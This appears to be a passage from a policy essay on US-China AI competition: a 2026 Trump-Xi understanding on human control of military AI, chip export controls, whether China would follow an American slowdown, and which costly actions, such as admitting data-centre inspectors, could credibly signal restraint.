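Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. On 20 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The agreement would not restrict AGI, since a country could keep people in charge of its weapons while training ever more capable models. The day before Bessent spoke, Trump had rejected global AI regulation while Xi called for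 cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

| Step in 2026 | What it requires |
|---|---|
| September: pacing proposals | Nothing of governments; Anthropic promises to admit evaluators |
| September: US-China dialogue and incident channel | Talks and communication, with no limits on AI |
| November: US rule on chips and remote access | Companies must obey it by law |
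| November: understanding on military AI | No published rules |
| November: Anthropic's training delay | Nothing; the company can end it |

The only legally binding step in the table intensifies the competition. *Recursive Self-Denial* (Rhodium Group, 2026) notes that the Commerce Department issued its rule days before Trump left for Shenzhen. Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement of the controls could raise American computing power in 2027 from six times China's total to twelve times.

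Supporters of the controls say a bigger lead would let the United States slow down safely. But officials in Beijing could just as easily conclude that the United States wants China to slow down so that America can win, and the controls could then make China less likely to hold back.

### What China might do if the United States stopped

Catching up with American AI companies would probably be easier for Chinese companies than moving ahead of them, a difference missing from the argument that "they will build it." If American companies stopped, Chinese companies could probably match their existing models within about a year, by Amodei's estimate of the gap. After that they would have to make new discoveries themselves, with far fewer chips and no newer American models to learn from. An American halt would therefore probably slow Chinese progress without stopping it.

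China may also care less about reaching AGI first than many Americans assume. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that China builds its strategy around applications, where its strength in manufacturing and infrastructure gives it an advantage. If so, a limit on the most advanced training might hurt China less than the United States. But that strategy could change quickly if Chinese leaders came to believe that AGI would decide who dominates the world.

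Smith argues that a slowdown can work only once China is truly afraid of AI. A serious accident in a Chinese laboratory might frighten Beijing more than another American essay would, because nobody there could dismiss the accident as a tactic for containing China.

### Whether others would follow

Very few smaller states could hope to beat the United States or China in an open race. But if both powers agreed to a long halt, smaller states would have time to catch up, and better algorithms would make that easier each year. The first to move ahead might gain an advantage it could never have won in an open race.

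The two powers would have strong ways to discourage other countries from pursuing AGI, since most countries depend on foreign chips and many depend on one of the two for trade or protection. Carlsmith describes a range of possible regimes, from fully voluntary to imposed by a single country, and thinks a large coalition could combine rewards with pressure. Similar pressure stopped nuclear weapons work in South Korea and Taiwan but not in North Korea, so pressure over AGI would probably persuade most countries but not all.

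A government that refused to join the agreement might still be unable to train a leading model. A rich country that already had hundreds of thousands of chips when the agreement took effect would be harder to stop. The coalition might have to threaten force, which would be less dangerous against a small state than against a nuclear power but could still draw in the small state's allies.

Private groups would not be parties to an agreement between states, so their conduct would depend on national law. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that a government could enforce limits on AI within its own borders if it seriously tried, but much less optimistic that it could check what a rival government does in secret. A deal between the two powers would help restrain companies, because most of the leading developers are in one country or the other. It would help against terrorists, who can already download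 older models, mainly by preventing companies from training new, more dangerous models that might leak.

### How a state could show that it was holding back

A statement is useful evidence of restraint only if a government that planned to race would be unlikely to make it. Suppose observers think there is a 30 per cent chance that a rival will hold back, and the rival then calls for human control of AI. If 90 per cent of governments that planned to hold back would make that statement, but so would 80 per cent of those that planned to race, the observers should raise their estimate only to about 33 per cent.

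Now suppose the rival lets foreign inspectors into its largest data centres, and that 60 per cent of restrained governments would accept this but only 5 per cent of racing ones. The estimated chance that the rival is restrained should rise to about 84 per cent, well above the 46 per cent at which holding back became the better choice in the version of Carlsmith's example above. These numbers are invented, but they show why an action that few racing governments would take can change a rival's mind when years of friendly statements have not.

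Several kinds of conduct would be more convincing than a speech, though each could also mislead:

| Conduct | What a racing state would give up | Why it might mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Admitting foreign inspectors to large data centres | The chance to train secretly at those sites | It may have a hidden site |
| Applying limits to military and intelligence projects | The projects it probably values most | It may move the work to a private company |
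| Using advanced chips only to run existing models | Time to train new ones | Its chips may be poorly suited to training |
| Stopping work on new training centres | Future computing power | It may lack money, electricity or chips |

Neither Washington nor Beijing had announced any of these steps by early December 2026. The last two are particularly hard to interpret in China's case, because a shortage of chips can look like restraint. A clearer sign would be China choosing not to do a large training run that it had the hardware to complete. For the United States, which has more chips than anyone else, the equivalent would be a legal limit on its leading companies that stayed in force even as Chinese models caught up.
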